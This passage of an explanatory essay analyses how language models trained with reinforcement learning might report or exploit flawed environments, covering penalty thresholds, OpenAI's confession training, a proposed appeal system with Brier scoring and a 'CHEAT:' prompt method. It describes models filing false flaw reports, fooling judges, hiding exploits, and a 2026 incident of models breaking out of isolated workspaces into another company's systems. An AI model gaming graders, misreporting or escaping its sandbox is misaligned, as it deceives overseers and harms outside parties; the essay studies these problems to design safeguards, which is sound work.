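A model can also learn to file false reports. Suppose an accepted report earns 2, a rejected one costs 1, and honest work earns 0.5 on average. If the judge accepts a share q of false reports, filing one earns

2q − (1 − q) = 3q − 1

which exceeds 0.5 when q is more than one half. A judge fooled that often would teach the model to report flaws that don't exist. On a hard task where honest work earns only 0.05, false reports pay once the judge accepts 35% of them.

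A larger penalty makes false reports less attractive, but it also discourages true ones. Suppose that submitting an exploit without reporting it earns 1, and that the judge accepts a share t of true reports. Reporting then beats exploiting only if 3t − 1 > 1, so t has to be above two thirds. The penalty changes both thresholds:

| Penalty for a rejected report | False reports beat honest work if the judge accepts more than | True reports beat exploiting if the judge accepts more than |
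|---:|---:|---:|
| 0 | 25% of them | 50% of them |
| 1 | 50% | 67% |
| 4 | 75% | 83% |

To choose a sensible penalty, the developer therefore first needs to measure how the judge treats both true and false reports. The planted flaws and secure environments in Dearnaley's scheme would supply those measurements.

Dearnaley would not normally penalize an occasional mistaken report. The model would get no update and would try the task again without the option to report. That seems fair when the mistake is honest, but it also gives the model a reason to make false reports, since some will succeed and the rest will go unpenalized. Dearnaley anticipates this and would penalize a model that makes false reports too often. The developer would have to start those penalties before the habit becomes common.

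### Objections and replies

The most serious objection is that training would teach the model to fool the judge of reports, just as it now teaches the model to fool the grader. Requiring a working demonstration removes many opportunities for this, but not all, because someone still has to decide whether the demonstrated behavior violates the instruction. Human review is safer but slow. If a model makes 64,000 attempts and files reports in 1% of them, reviewing the 640 reports at two hours each would take 1,280 hours. Merging duplicates would help, since many reports on the same task would describe the same flaw.

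Halting training for every report would also be expensive. The developer could instead switch to spare environments while it investigates, or leave the affected attempts out of the update. Supporters of these schemes expect reports to become rarer as the developer repairs the easy flaws and penalizes false alarms. That is plausible for a fixed set of environments, but developers keep adding new ones.

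A model might also hunt for flaws instead of doing the task, particularly when the task is hard. OpenAI's work on confession training offers a way to limit this. The model finishes its task and then, in a separate phase, has to say whether it cheated. The trainer scores the confession for honesty and uses that score to adjust only the confession, so the model gains nothing extra by cheating just to have something to confess. Trainers could separate reports of flaws from the task in the same way.

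The developer still has to decide what to do with the attempt that revealed the flaw. Rewarding it may teach the model to cheat, and penalizing it gives the model a reason to hide the exploit. Leaving it out of the training update avoids both problems, but a model that has noticed a flaw then has little reason to do the task well. The model also uses the same weights for the task and the confession, so what it learns while confessing can still affect its work. Dearnaley adds that practice at finding exploits could improve the model's hacking skills, which dishonest users might later use.

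Confession training does not show that the whole arrangement works, because it did not use the confessions to repair environments. Rewarding models for reports during training remains untested, as does the check with a weaker model.

### A right to appeal

In July 2026, OpenAI models undergoing cybersecurity evaluations broke out of their isolated workspaces and into another company's systems (OpenAI, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead*, 2026). One proposed response is to give models a right of appeal, so that a model with an impossible task has an alternative to cheating. The model could suspend its work and argue that the task cannot be done or that the grader is wrong. It would have to attach evidence that is easy to check, such as proof that a required file is missing, or ask a precise question whose answer would let it continue. A judge that uses little compute would decide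 clear cases and pass doubtful ones to more capable judges and, if necessary, to a person. If the appeal succeeded because the task was impossible, the developer would cancel the attempt.

The model would also state a probability p that its appeal will succeed. The trainer then scores that forecast with the Brier score, a penalty equal to

(p − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the real chance of success is 20%, a model that says 20% has an average penalty of 0.16. One that says 90% has an average penalty of 0.65. The model does best by stating the true chance, so it gains nothing by calling every weak appeal a strong one.

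However, the Brier score does not stop pointless appeals, because a model that files a hopeless appeal and gives it zero probability of success gets a perfect score. The developer would need another rule, such as hearing only appeals with a stated probability above some minimum. The model is also forecasting the judge's decision, so if the judge keeps making the same mistake, a well-calibrated model will learn to predict that mistake.

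A model could avoid any penalty by never appealing. To prevent this, under the proposal, the trainer would interrupt some attempts at random and require the model to estimate how likely an appeal would be to succeed. A high estimate would count against a model that had not appealed. The developer would also include tasks it knows are broken, though the model may learn to recognize them and appeal only on those.

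Nobody has tested the complete appeal system, and its design is explicitly speculative. OpenAI says it is expanding its use of a simpler version, in which graders reward models for correctly identifying broken tasks, asking for clarification or stopping safely. It has not published results for this change, so it is not yet known how often the models give up on tasks they could have solved.

A more modest method does not reward reports. Before the real training run, the developer trains a separate copy of the model with a prompt that asks it to exploit any flaw it finds and to write "CHEAT:" followed by an explanation each time. People search the output for that word, check the explanations and fix the environment. The developer then starts the real run with a normal prompt. A researcher who tried this reported that it worked in one environment, but had done very little testing. The method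 can miss habits that the model follows without reasoning about them, such as flattery. Its advantage is that the developer can discard the copy, along with any tendency to cheat that it learned.
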